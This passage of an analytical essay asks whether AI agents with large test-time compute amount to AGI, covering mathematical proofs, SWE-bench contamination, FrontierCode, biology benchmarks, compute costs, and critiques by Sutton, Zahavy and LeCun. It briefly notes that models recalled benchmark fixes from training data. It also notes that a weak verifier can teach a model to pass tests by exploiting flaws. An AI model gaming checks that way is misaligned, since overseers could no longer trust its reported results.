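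But even in "one shot", the model could still try ideas and revise them in its chain of thought. At one point it wrote that the enormous degree of some constructions might be a source of counterexamples and that "Number fields deserve a closer look." The phrase also doesn't tell us how often the same model would fail. OpenAI later measured its models' success rates on this problem with different amounts of test-time compute, which would have been pointless if every attempt succeeded. So the result counts against the premise that novel problems require agents, but they may still require a lot of computation at the time of use.

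Agents still seem to help as the work gets longer. OpenAI's agents spent 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, another of the Millennium problems, according to *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?* (Awan, 2026). It is hard to imagine a model writing 17 million lines of Lean correctly without compiling any of them along the way.

Mathematics is also the subject in which a model can most easily do without a loop. The unit distance problem's statement and already published theorems contained all the information the model needed, so its inability to observe the world did not matter.

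## Troubleshooting software and laboratory work

Unlike the unit distance problem, which came with all the information needed to solve it, troubleshooting usually starts with incomplete evidence. The task is to find the cause of a fault in a particular system, and the missing evidence is often in the system itself, such as in a log file or a mislabelled bottle. According to the popular claim, current AI cannot do this because it only retrieves.

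### One fault, three diagnoses

Django, a widely used toolkit for building websites in Python, once accepted usernames that ended in a line break. It checked each name against the pattern `^[\w.@+-]+$`, which allows letters, digits and a few symbols. The dollar sign marks the end of the name, but in Python it also matches just before a final line break. Django's developers fixed this by replacing the dollar sign with `\Z`, which matches only at the end.

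A model can produce this fix from memory. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the old pattern, the new one and the line numbers of the change when given only the fault's ID in a public test.

A model that had never seen this fault or its fix could find the fix by reasoning from general knowledge of Python. The pattern, combined with how Python treats the dollar sign, implies that a trailing line break would get through.

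An agent could also find the fault by running tests. Django would reject the name "anna" with a line break in the middle but accept it with one at the end. That would suggest that the fault is in the part of the pattern that handles the end of the name, and the agent could change that part and repeat the test.

All three methods lead to the same fix here, but they would not on a website where the same symptom had a different cause. For example, the pattern might already be correct, but a script that imports members from a spreadsheet might never run the check. The remembered fix would then change nothing. Reasoning about the pattern would show that it was correct, but not how the bad names got in. An agent that tried to register one bad name through the web form and import another would find that only the imported name was accepted.

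### Why OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified

The Django fault is one of 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in 2024 and which became a standard test of coding agents. Each problem began as a real issue report from one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the code as it was before the fix, and has to change the code so that it passes every test in a set the model has not seen. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass once the fault is gone, while others check that everything else still works.

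In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the models or the test caused the remaining failures. It had engineers review 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found that 59.4% of these, about 82 problems, had serious flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible to pass. Those problems make up 16% of the test, so a model that solved every problem except them would score about 84%, close to what the best models already scored.

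Most of the flaws were in tests that rejected correct fixes. One test required a function named `get_annotation`, which the complaint never mentioned, so a fix that gave the function another name failed. Other tests checked for changes that the complaint didn't describe. One complaint described a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests covered three.

The other reason was that some of the problems were in the models' training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them required a setting called `edit_only`, which the complaint did not ask for, and GPT-5.2's chain of thought shows that it remembered the setting from a later version of Django. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced details of some problems or their fixes, occasionally word for word. GPT-5 had been given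 the fixes, so in the most serious cases another model checked that it had not revealed too much.

This is clear evidence of retrieval. The flawed tests made retrieval more valuable, because a model can rarely get an unmentioned name right without remembering it. But OpenAI did not measure how much memory raised the scores. The audit therefore shows that some successes came from recall, but it does not show that the models were unable to diagnose faults.

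Finding a replacement has been hard. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, on which it had found much less contamination. OpenAI later audited that test and estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken too.

### Whether a maintainer would accept the change

An agent can pass a sound test without doing the job well. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had project maintainers judge changes that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. Agents from mid-2024 to late 2025 had written the changes. The maintainers, who decide what goes into a project's code, would have refused roughly half of them, even after METR allowed for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions. METR does not consider this a fundamental limit, because the agents had no chance to revise their work after criticism, as a human programmer would.

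Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, built a test around the maintainer's decision. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Introducing FrontierCode*, when the first version launched in June, that existing tests had already shown that models could write correct code, and that the question now was whether they could write good code. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes the harder version that followed in October. More than 20 experienced open-source developers built tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. Their criteria cover correctness, design and how well a change fits the rest of the code. A change that fails any "blocking" criterion scores zero, and other changes receive a weighted total.

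Many of the criteria test what Cognition calls thoroughness. For example, the instructions may describe a fault in one part of a program but not mention that a similar part has the same fault. A model that fixes only the reported fault follows the instructions but leaves the program broken. To find the other, it has to search the code for a problem nobody has reported, which is much closer to troubleshooting than following a detailed specification is.

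| Model, at its best reasoning effort | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Drop, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

The gap between the first and last of these models grew from 10 points on the old version to 28 on the new one. The new tasks are larger as well as stricter, so thoroughness may explain only part of the difference.

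In November Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the highest score in the comparison on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, had scored 32.4%. On average, at least 49.1% of Fable 5.2's attempts must have met every blocking criterion, because a change that fails one scores zero and no change can score above 100%. The score is not the share of changes that maintainers would accept, because an acceptable change can still lose points for lesser faults.

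Memory could still help on FrontierCode, since its tasks come from open-source projects, but in 80% of the tasks the developers' reference solution differs from the change the project originally adopted, often because a review had found subtle errors in that change. A model that reproduced the original change from memory might therefore lose points for those errors. This makes FrontierCode a better test of troubleshooting than SWE-bench Verified, and the best models now do well on about half of it.

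### Finding the cause in a running system

Most coding problems start with a complaint that includes part of the diagnosis. The title of the Django problem, for example, identifies both the faulty component and the input it fails to catch. But when a running system starts performing badly, people may know only that some measurement has fallen.

*Diagnosing a performance regression on Terminal-Bench with Docent* (Transluce, 2026) describes the use of AI to help diagnose a fault in a test of AI. Terminal-Bench measures how well agents carry out complex tasks by typing commands. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex had scored 6.5 percentage points below the older GPT-5 Codex, although both used the same harness. Transluce, a research organization, repeated the test and found a gap of 11.4 points. It then used Docent, its tool for analysing records of agents' work, to compare one model's failures with the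 other's successes on the same tasks.

Docent found a probable cause in under an hour. GPT-5.1 Codex ran out of time in 49% of its attempts, compared with 29% for GPT-5 Codex. The newer model tended to start long processes, such as training runs and large installations, and its instructions didn't mention a time limit. On tasks where neither model ran out of time, GPT-5.1 Codex scored 7 points higher.

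The explanation is plausible, but the last comparison does not prove it. Leaving out the tasks with timeouts also leaves out many of the longest ones, and GPT-5.1 Codex might be worse at those for another reason. Rerunning both models with a longer time limit would be a more decisive test. This is also a single case that Transluce chose to demonstrate its own product, so it shows that such a diagnosis is possible but not how often one would succeed.

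*GeneBench-Pro* measures a related skill in biology, noticing that something is wrong with an analysis and changing course. It has 129 long problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 28.7% of them at its highest reasoning level, and the more expensive GPT-5.6 Sol Pro solved 31.5%. The earlier GPT-5.4 solved 8.9%, and the best model from another company, Claude Opus 4.8, solved 16.0%.

The models often completed much of the work and identified the warning signs but failed to act on them. They chose the wrong statistical method or kept to an explanation that had seemed plausible at first. Claude Opus 4.7 made the same kind of mistake in the ARC-AGI-3 games, when it continued to assume there was a teleporting character. Looking up the answer would not fix this, because the model already has the evidence it needs. These scores predate GPT-6 and had more than tripled between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol,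 so they are a poor guide to the newest models' abilities.

### Laboratory questions that resist a search

When an experiment fails, a laboratory scientist often relies on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that scientists rarely publish. Test designers use this knowledge to write questions that a model cannot answer by finding the right paper.

OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench takes its questions from experts' unpublished laboratory experience, so a model is unlikely to have memorized the questions or their answers. It may still have learned of similar failures in other experiments, as any experienced scientist has. OpenAI uses the benchmark to judge whether a model could help someone misuse biology, and reports the results in system cards, its published accounts of how it tested a model. The test appears in the *GPT-5.5 Instant* card (May 2026) and the *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum*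 (October 2026).

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) offers a clearer comparison with people. According to the summary in LLM Stats' *Virology Capabilities Test*, dozens of virologists with PhDs contributed to its 322 questions, which combine text and images and cover practical laboratory knowledge. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the experts.

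The experts' low average suggests that a search seldom turns up the answers. Virologists may still solve more than one in five problems in their own laboratories, where they can look again or repeat a step. The format of a question can also lower scores. OpenAI's cards include a multi-select virology test, which requires picking every correct statement. If a question lists five statements and gives no partial credit, someone who judges each statement correctly 75% of the time will get the whole question right only 24% of the time (0.75⁵).

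Models have continued to improve on the VCT. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports that the latest model scored about 61%, roughly three points above GPT-6 Astra, compared with an expert baseline of 21.6%. SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risks, tested a version with some safeguards turned off and left out questions the model refused to answer. The score therefore reflects the model's knowledge rather than how much help the public can get from it.

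GPT-6.2 Astra also scored about 61% on a revised VCT that SecureBio designed to be harder to solve with shortcuts, which suggests that clues in the wording did not produce much of the original score. But progress is uneven, since the model did worse than earlier ones on two other biology tests, including one of highly specialized knowledge.

These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that AI cannot troubleshoot because it only looks things up. The experts could also look things up, and the models still scored far higher. The models may be adapting a vast number of published cases, but if that is enough to beat specialists on unfamiliar failures, retrieval in this broad sense is a much smaller handicap than the claim implies.

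### What written questions leave out

The writer of a troubleshooting question has already chosen which facts to include, while a scientist in a real laboratory has to pick out the relevant facts from everything that happened. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* makes a similar criticism of tests built on images from scientific papers, since everyday work involves failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations. In November 2026 the company introduced BioBasicsBench, which gives agents raw data from 100 routine laboratory tasks. This is closer to the real job, although the agents still work from data that someone else collected.

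A written question also rarely requires the solver to choose the next measurement. Suppose an experiment has failed for one of eight equally likely reasons. A scientist who tests them one at a time will need 4.4 tests on average, since ruling out seven identifies the eighth. If each test can instead rule out half of the remaining reasons, three tests are always enough. The difference hardly matters in software when a test takes a second. If each test requires growing cells for two weeks, testing one reason at a time takes almost nine weeks on average, while ruling out half at a time takes six.

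To choose experiments well, a scientist has to predict what each one is likely to show. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes Bio-Probe, a new OpenAI test of that ability. The model reads about an experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates how likely the results are to support the hypothesis. The results come from seven academics who have not yet made them public, so the model cannot have read them. But there are only 21 results, and someone tossing a coin for each would get at least 15 right about 4% of the time, so only a very high score would be strong evidence that a model can make these predictions.

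Hands-on work is even harder to test in writing. Turner also describes a Sequitur Research evaluation that measured how much of a laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra could complete on its own, using three harmless organisms. The evaluation was entirely simulated, so the model handled no physical materials and faced only the faults programmed into the simulation. Robots could eventually do the physical work. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on a simulated robotics test, compared with 27.6% for Fable 5.1.

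Agents do best when the whole job takes place on a computer. In another of SecureBio's tests, an agent had to rebuild published AI tools for biology from the papers that described them. A version of GPT-6.2 Astra without biological safeguards scored between 77.9% and 106.6%, depending on the tool, and in some cases did better than the published results. An agent doing this work can run its program, see the error and try again within minutes. In experiments with living cells, more computing power can speed up interpreting a result and planning the next test, but it doesn't make the cells grow faster.

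## How much computation is needed, and how quickly

"Large real-time compute" can mean four things. A task may require a lot of total computation, a long series of steps that each depend on the last, an answer within a fraction of a second, or many copies of a model running at once. A task can be demanding in one of these ways and not in the others, though forecasts often treat them as a single requirement.

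### Four demands in one phrase

When Anthropic's agents wrote a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that a computer can check from start to finish, the limit was the total amount of work, since nobody needed the proof quickly. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that the first version, published in September, took dozens of agents 11 days and about 6 billion output tokens. Because the work could be divided well among agents, 1,000 of them later reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours, with a third as many tokens. Each agent averaged about 19 tokens per second, so a single agent working at that pace would have needed more than three years.

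Some work doesn't split up. Suppose a derivation takes 10 million tokens, each step needs the one before it, and the model writes 80 tokens per second. It will take 35 hours, and another thousand copies of the model won't shorten that. More generally, if a share *s* of a job must run in sequence and *k* copies divide the rest equally, the job takes

*s* + (1 − *s*) / *k*

of the time one copy would need. With *s* at 5%, a thousand copies finish only about 20 times sooner than one. Customers can buy some sequential speed. Anthropic charges double for a fast mode of Claude Fable 5.2 that writes up to 2.5 times as quickly, which would cut the 35 hours to 14.

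Engineers normally use "real time" to mean that a computation must meet a live deadline, although people who say that AGI needs real-time compute usually mean the total amount of computation. If a glass slides off a table 75 centimetres high, a robot has 0.39 seconds to catch it. At 80 tokens per second, a language model could write about 31 tokens in that time, if it started at once. But *Behold Mythos!* lists a delay of 108 seconds before Claude Fable 5 produced its first token. The robot needs a small network that reacts in a few milliseconds, and extra computation for thinking would not help it catch the glass.

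The number of copies matters most for a service such as a telephone helpline. One call takes little computation, but a million people may call at once. Agents also need ordinary computers to run their commands. When Martin's team put about 100 agents on one shared machine, it ran short of memory, disk space or processing power so often that more than half of the runs had to stop or restart.

### What a run costs

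AI companies charge by the token, with separate prices for input and output. An agent sends its whole history to the model again with every action, and companies charge much less for input that the model has recently processed. If a run uses *I* million tokens of new input, *R* million of repeated input and *W* million of written output, at prices *p*, *q* and *r* per million, then

cost = *I* × *p* + *R* × *q* + *W* × *r*.

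For Fable 5.2, Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, lists *p* = $8, *q* = $0.20 and *r* = $40. Claude wrote 31 million output tokens while finding its bound on the zeros of the zeta function, so the output would cost

31 × $40 = $1,240.

The model that found the bound was unreleased and had no listed price, so Fable 5.2's price is a stand-in. The sum also leaves out the input, which can cost more than the output. For the Bun port, Willison (2026) gives 5.9 billion tokens of new input, 72 billion of repeated input and 690 million of output. At Fable 5's price of $50 per million output tokens, the output cost $34,500 of the $165,000 total. If the zeta run had the same mix of tokens, it would cost about $4,000 at Fable 5.2's prices.

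Token counts don't include the computation Claude's agents used to run their scripts on ordinary computers. They also leave out the work of the two mathematicians at Anthropic who studied the result, the two outside experts who examined the paper, and the other Anthropic employee who worked with Claude on the Lean version. The sum also excludes the computation used to train the model.

Failed attempts at other problems can cost more in total than the successes. In October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 open problems in mathematics, out of about 4,000 it had given its model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates very roughly that each result took between 1 and 20 million tokens and cost $100 to $1,000. OpenAI described 63% of the results as full solutions, or about one for every 17 problems attempted. If each failure cost as much as a success, each full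 solution cost between $1,700 and $17,000 once the failures are included. That is still cheap compared with a mathematician's salary for the months such a problem might take.

### The price of rewriting Copilot

GitHub's rewrite of the software that runs its Copilot agent cost about as much as the Bun project but took a different amount of time. In *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, Stephen Toub (2026), who led the project, describes how agents turned a TypeScript program into more than 800,000 lines of Rust. *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) puts the time at about 14.5 weeks and the token bill at roughly $120,000, or 15 cents a line.

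That comes to about $1,200 a day, while the Bun port cost about $15,000 a day for 11 days. Both projects needed a lot of computation in total, but only the Bun port needed it quickly, largely because of how the teams organized the work. Sumner translated all of Bun at once, while GitHub replaced its program in pieces as other engineers kept adding features. In *Making the migration affordable*, Downie (2026) counts 128 separate sets of changes and describes one part of the job that Toub divided among 15 agent sessions.

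*The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that, by Toub's own accounting, the project also took about three weeks of his time. The $120,000 also excludes the time other engineers spent connecting the new code to existing products and reviewing changes. Toub estimates that a whole team would once have needed a year or two. If the team had five engineers at $200,000 a year each, it would have cost $1–2 million, and the tokens cost 6–12% of that. Toub works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells Copilot, so his estimate of the saving may be generous. But even if the team would have cost half as much, the tokens would come to only 12–24% of its cost.

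### Where more thinking stops helping

A chart in OpenAI's announcement of o1, its first reasoning model, shows accuracy on the AIME mathematics contest rising from around 20% to around 80% with about a hundred times as much test-time compute. On average, each tenfold increase added 30 percentage points, so the second 30 points took ten times as much compute as the first. A third tenfold increase could not add another 30 points, because the score would exceed 100%.

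On harder work the gains can stop well before that. Franzen reports that Fable 5.2 cost an average of $6.72 per task on the coding test FrontierCode 2.0 when it ran at "high" effort. At "max", the highest setting, it cost $44.70 and scored lower than at the setting just below. Using a stronger model can also cost less than having a weaker one think longer. Opus 5.5 costs half as much per token as Fable 5.2, but it needed maximum effort to score about the same as Fable at "high", and cost $12.82 per task.

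Fable 5 showed a similar pattern on Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business. It did best at high effort, not maximum effort, according to a correction in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Neither result shows why more thinking failed to help, and a small difference between two settings could be due to chance. A model that keeps reviewing its work can change a right answer to a wrong one, and a model that takes on too much can run out of time, as GPT-5.1 Codex did on Terminal-Bench.

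### Ord's argument about rising costs

The best-known graph of AI progress, from METR, shows that the 50% time horizon of leading models has grown exponentially for years. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, the philosopher Toby Ord points out that the graph omits how much the models cost to run on tasks of that length. He divides the cost of a task at a model's time horizon by the hours a person would need for it, and calls the result the model's "hourly" cost.

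If an agent's hourly cost stays level, a task that is twice as long costs twice as much, as it would with a person. If the hourly cost rises as tasks get longer, companies are partly buying the longer horizons with more computation. Ord estimates that GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. Two hours is close to GPT-5's horizon, so about half of the attempts fail, and each success costs nearly $500. For o3, at its horizon of an hour and a half, he puts the cost at $350 an hour, more than a person would charge. If the trend continued, METR's graph would show what AI can do regardless of cost, rather than what it can do at a practical price.

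According to *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Ord argues more broadly that most recent gains in reasoning come from using much more compute every time a model runs. He compared o1's curve for test-time compute with another in the same announcement, on which a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised accuracy by only about 33 points. Matching the 60-point gain through training would therefore take about two such increases, or 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. A company pays for training once, however many customers it has, but pays for test-time compute on every task.

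Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that reinforcement learning helps largely by letting models make good use of longer outputs, and that hard new tasks are therefore expensive at first. But it questions the 10,000 figure, because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the chart's horizontal axis and Ord had few points to estimate the slopes from. Better training methods may also have made the training curve steeper since then.

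Epoch AI's main objection is that every model in Ord's analysis was among the best when it came out, so the comparison shows what it costs to do something new, but not what the same thing costs a year later. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell by a factor of only about three in eight months, or roughly five per year. Overall, Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a fixed level of ability falls by a factor of five to ten each year.

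Much of that fall must come from cheap models reaching a level of performance that only expensive ones had before, and from models needing fewer tokens to reach it. Token prices within a class of model fall too slowly to explain all of it. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, finds that they halve about every 1.1 years for the cheapest models and every 1.55 years for mid-priced ones. Prices within a class can also drop suddenly. The tokens for the Bun port would cost about $89,000 at Fable 5.2's prices, 46% less than the July estimate, mainly because repeated input has become much cheaper.

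Epoch AI lists several reasons why the fall in costs might slow. Very small models may never make good general agents, however well companies train them. Models trained to imitate larger ones tend to be brittle and do better on benchmarks than elsewhere, so benchmark costs may exaggerate the fall.

Comparing agents' costs with wages also weakens Ord's case. Using METR's data, one critic found that the ratio of an agent's cost to a person's, measured at each leading model's time horizon, had not risen from one model to the next. Time horizons still doubled about every three months when the critic limited an agent's spending on each task to 1/32 of what a person would cost. Ord is right that a graph of abilities needs a graph of costs beside it, but the evidence that costs will hold back the trend is weak.

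### Moving the work into training

A company can often choose whether to pay for computation during training or during use. If training costs *T* and each of *N* tasks costs *c*, the total is

*T* + *N* × *c*.

Suppose another $1 million of training would reduce the cost of a task from $50 to $5. The training would pay for itself after about 22,000 tasks ($1,000,000 / $45), so it would be worthwhile for a common kind of programming job but not for a proof that one person wants once.

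The data for such training comes from successful long runs. A company has an expensive model attempt many tasks, perhaps dozens of times each, and keeps the runs that a verifier accepts. It then trains another model, which may be much smaller, to write the text of those runs. The new model learns the path that worked without repeating the earlier failed attempts. If the company also prefers the shorter of two successful runs, the model learns to be brief. AlphaGo Zero learned from its own searches in much the same way.

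Like reinforcement learning, this method needs some successes to start with, so someone has to run the long search at least once, on the same task or one similar enough for the training to carry over. If a poor verifier accepts runs that passed a test by exploiting a flaw, the new model will learn to do that with little computation too.

### Why the first success costs most

Of the two proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem, the second used a third as many tokens as the first, took about a ninth of the time, and had code one-seventh as long. But its agents started with 47 lemmas, smaller results that the first team had already proved, along with a list of 60 statements to aim for. They also used a newer model and a different harness. Nobody has separated the effects of these differences, so the savings can't be credited to the model alone.

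Searches for something unknown take the most computation. Willison notes that Anthropic spent $100,000 on tokens using Claude Mythos Preview to look for weaknesses in cryptography. Others can then confirm a weakness just by following the published description. Mathematical proofs and working programs also usually take far less computation to check or copy than to find.

The first AGI might therefore need enormous computation for a task that costs very little two years later. Epoch AI gives the example of an AI that could reproduce the web interface of a complex economic model for $50,000. If costs fell tenfold each year, the same job would cost $500 after two years. Near-term AGI could then need large test-time compute when it is first demonstrated but no longer need it by the time most people use it.

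The saving in computation applies only to work that resembles earlier work. By Chollet's definition, AGI has to learn new skills efficiently, and learning each one is similar to a first success, so the saving wouldn't apply. A system that met something unfamiliar every day would keep needing the larger amount of computation. But people's jobs involve a lot of repetition, so most tasks would come to need less.

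### How many agents could run at once

Whether present data centres have enough capacity depends on how many agents they could run at the same time. Companies don't publish most of the figures this requires, so the following assumptions are round guesses:

- Data centres worldwide contain AI chips equal to 20 million of Nvidia's H100, each capable of about 10¹⁵ operations per second.
- A quarter of them are available for agents. The rest are busy with training and other services, or idle.
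- The model uses 100 billion weights for each token, at two operations per weight, so a token takes 2 × 10¹¹ operations.
- A chip achieves 10% of its maximum speed while writing, which gives 500 tokens per second.
- Reading input takes up two-thirds of the chip's time, which leaves an average of about 167 written tokens per second.
- Each agent writes 20 tokens per second, about the average in the second Fermat run.

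Each chip can then run 167 / 20, or about 8.3 agents, and the total is

5,000,000 × 8.3 ≈ 42 million agents.

Using ten times as many weights per token would reduce this to about 4 million, and using a fifth as many would raise it to about 210 million. Long histories would also lower the figure, because each agent's history takes up memory on the chips.

Even the low figure is enough for 4,000 teams as large as the one that reproduced the Fermat proof, so supply should not prevent a first AGI unless it needs far more than a thousand agents. Supply could still limit routine use. If an agent gets as much done in an hour as a person does, 42 million agents working all 168 hours of the week could do the work of about 176 million people working 40 hours, or about 5% of the world's workforce. Today's chips could not run ten agents at once for every office worker.

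## Would iterating agents with enough computation be AGI, and when?

Today's data centres could run millions of agents at once. If AGI required only iteration and computing power, it would be very close or already here. Several prominent researchers think it requires something else, but they disagree about what.

### Discoveries and examples

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued in June 2026 that supervised generative models cannot make discoveries. His reasoning, in outline, is that supervised training rewards a model for matching examples, and a discovery is not in any of the examples. The training therefore cannot teach the model that a strange new answer is better than a familiar one.

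AlphaEvolve looks like a counterexample to Sutton's argument, because it found a new way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices even though the weights of its LLM never changed during a run. A defender of Sutton could answer that the LLM only supplied guesses, and that the discovery came from trying them, scoring them and keeping the best, which is close to how reinforcement learning works. That answer seems right, but it makes the argument support iterating agents. The argument is also weaker against reasoning models, whose training already includes a lot of trial and reward.

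Obtaining the scores is the harder problem. A person had to write AlphaEvolve's evaluator, and an agent that must decide for itself what counts as success has no human-written evaluator.

### The jump to a new hypothesis

Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind thinks that models lack abduction, one of three kinds of inference he distinguishes in *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026). Deduction goes from a rule and a case to a result. For example, the shopkeeper's faulty program cuts numbers at commas and this file contains a comma, so the total will be too low. Induction goes from many cases and their results to the rule. Abduction starts from a surprising result and proposes an explanation, which can be a case (perhaps there is a comma in the file) or a new rule.

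Zahavy accepts that models are good at induction and are rapidly mastering deduction, but he calls them "structurally incapable" of the abduction that scientific invention requires. His example is Einstein's general theory of relativity:

1. The theory rests on new axioms, such as the equivalence principle, which states that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects.
2. Einstein could not have deduced the axioms, because deduction starts from axioms.
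3. He could not have induced them from data either, because Newton's theory fitted almost all of it. The one known anomaly was a small shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet.
4. He reached them by imagining what a falling person, or a physicist in an accelerating lift, would experience.
5. An LLM has only descriptions of such experiences, so it cannot do the same.

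The third premise is weaker than it looks. Zahavy thinks an AI searching the literature could plausibly notice a contradiction like the one between Newton's gravity, which acts at a distance, and the newer theories of electromagnetic fields. He replies that finding a contradiction is different from finding the right axioms to resolve it. That is true, but a model can check whether its proposed axioms resolve the contradiction, even when the data provide no test.

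Zahavy also concedes that a model could plausibly derive general relativity if someone supplied Einstein's assumptions. In 1913 Einstein and his friend Marcel Grossmann had nearly the right equations but rejected them, because they wrongly believed that the equations disagreed with Newton's law in weak gravity. Einstein took two years to correct the mistake. Zahavy thinks that current systems could in theory find such an error by systematically trying different sets of assumptions.

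The ARC puzzles are a problem for the fifth premise. Zahavy says they require abduction, since a few examples are too little data for induction. The best models now solve over 95% of the second set, so they can infer at least some hidden rules from very little evidence, although practice on similar puzzles may have helped. Troubleshooting is also abduction, of the kind that looks for a case. Zahavy answers that the ARC puzzles test the logical leap but not the physical imagination that guided Einstein's leap. Their rules also combine familiar ideas such as symmetry, whereas Einstein had to change what "gravity" meant.

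Other researchers share some of Zahavy's doubts. In *LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire*, Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann (2026) say that models' ability to infer hidden explanations is poorly understood, and they introduce a test of it called Elenchos. A more direct test of Zahavy's claim would be to train a model only on text from before 1907, when Einstein thought of the equivalence principle, and see whether the model ever proposed it. A failure would be hard to interpret, because far less text survives from that period than modern models train on.

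Even if Zahavy is right, a definition of AGI that required a jump like Einstein's would exclude almost every human. Zahavy limits his proposal to the physical sciences, so it does not conflict with the new proofs in mathematics. He suggests giving AI an interactive simulated world where it could, for example, cut the lift's cable and experience what follows.

### Predicting what an action will do

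Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, also thinks AI needs world models, but for everyday actions as well as for revolutions in physics. In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), he defines a world model as something that predicts the next state of the world from its present state and an imagined action:

next state = *f*(present state, action).

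A system with a good *f* can simulate many sequences of actions and carry out the one it predicts will end closest to its goal. LeCun argues that people plan this way in new situations and that a pure LLM cannot. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that almost no current agents can predict the outcomes of their actions, which makes them possibly dangerous.

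LeCun has a technical reason for doubting that LLMs will learn such a model by predicting more kinds of data. A language model can give every token in its vocabulary a probability because the vocabulary is finite and fairly small. There are too many possible images to give each one a probability. Even the simple screen of an ARC-AGI-3 game, with 64 × 64 cells in 16 colours, has 16⁴⁰⁹⁶ possible states, or about 10⁴⁹³². Real video also contains many details that the earlier frames don't determine. LeCun says that cutting the frames into small squares and treating those as tokens "doesn't work that well".

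Scientists deal with this by ignoring most of the details. The gas law *PV* = *nRT* predicts a gas's pressure without tracking individual molecules. LeCun's alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture, also leaves out details. One network learns to summarize what it observes, and another predicts the next summary rather than the next image. The main difficulty is stopping the first network from giving everything the same summary, which would make prediction easy but useless. LeCun's company, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to develop world models.

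One objection is that language models can write world models even if they aren't world models themselves. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, one team's agent wrote a working copy of each game and used it to plan. Such a program takes a state and a move and returns the next state, which fits LeCun's definition of a world model exactly. Coding agents can also often work without predicting the result of a change, because they can run it, look at what happened and undo it.

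LeCun could fairly reply that these worlds are predictable. A short program can describe a game in which the same move always has the same effect, but nobody knows how to write one that predicts how a wet towel will fold. A robot also can't undo breaking a glass. His argument is therefore strongest for physical work, and whether it bears on AGI depends on whether AGI has to do such work. Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, based on ten mental abilities, would leave most of it out, while OpenAI's, based on "most economically valuable work", might not. LeCun dislikes the term AGI because he thinks human intelligence is specialized, and he points out that a $30 gadget can beat most people at chess.

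LeCun also objects to the cost of training. Experts can write model answers to common questions, but there are always rarer ones, on which a system that seemed brilliant "suddenly looks totally stupid", as the altered riddles showed. He also says that a developer must train an LLM for every situation it may meet, but the results on secret games with unfamiliar rules make that hard to accept for the newest agents. He might not count those agents as pure LLMs, since he excludes systems that generate many candidates and choose among them. In that case, much of his criticism applies to one component of the agents rather than to the agents as a whole.

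### Learning that lasts beyond the task

A new employee is usually more useful after a year than on the first day. An agent's weights normally stay the same however long it works, so it may be no better at the job a year later unless its notes have improved. Such an agent lacks what researchers call continual learning. More computation during a task doesn't fix this, because what the agent works out is lost when the task ends unless something saves it.

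Notes are the usual answer. Astra did far better at the ARC-AGI-3 games when the harness kept its earlier reasoning, so good record-keeping can clearly do a lot within a task. A whole year is much harder. An agent that writes 20 tokens per second for 2,000 working hours produces

20 × 3,600 × 2,000 = 144 million tokens.

If the model can read a million tokens at once, it has to leave out more than 99% of that history whenever it acts. People also forget most of their working lives, but practice changes them in ways they could not write down, and notes can only preserve what somebody has put into words.

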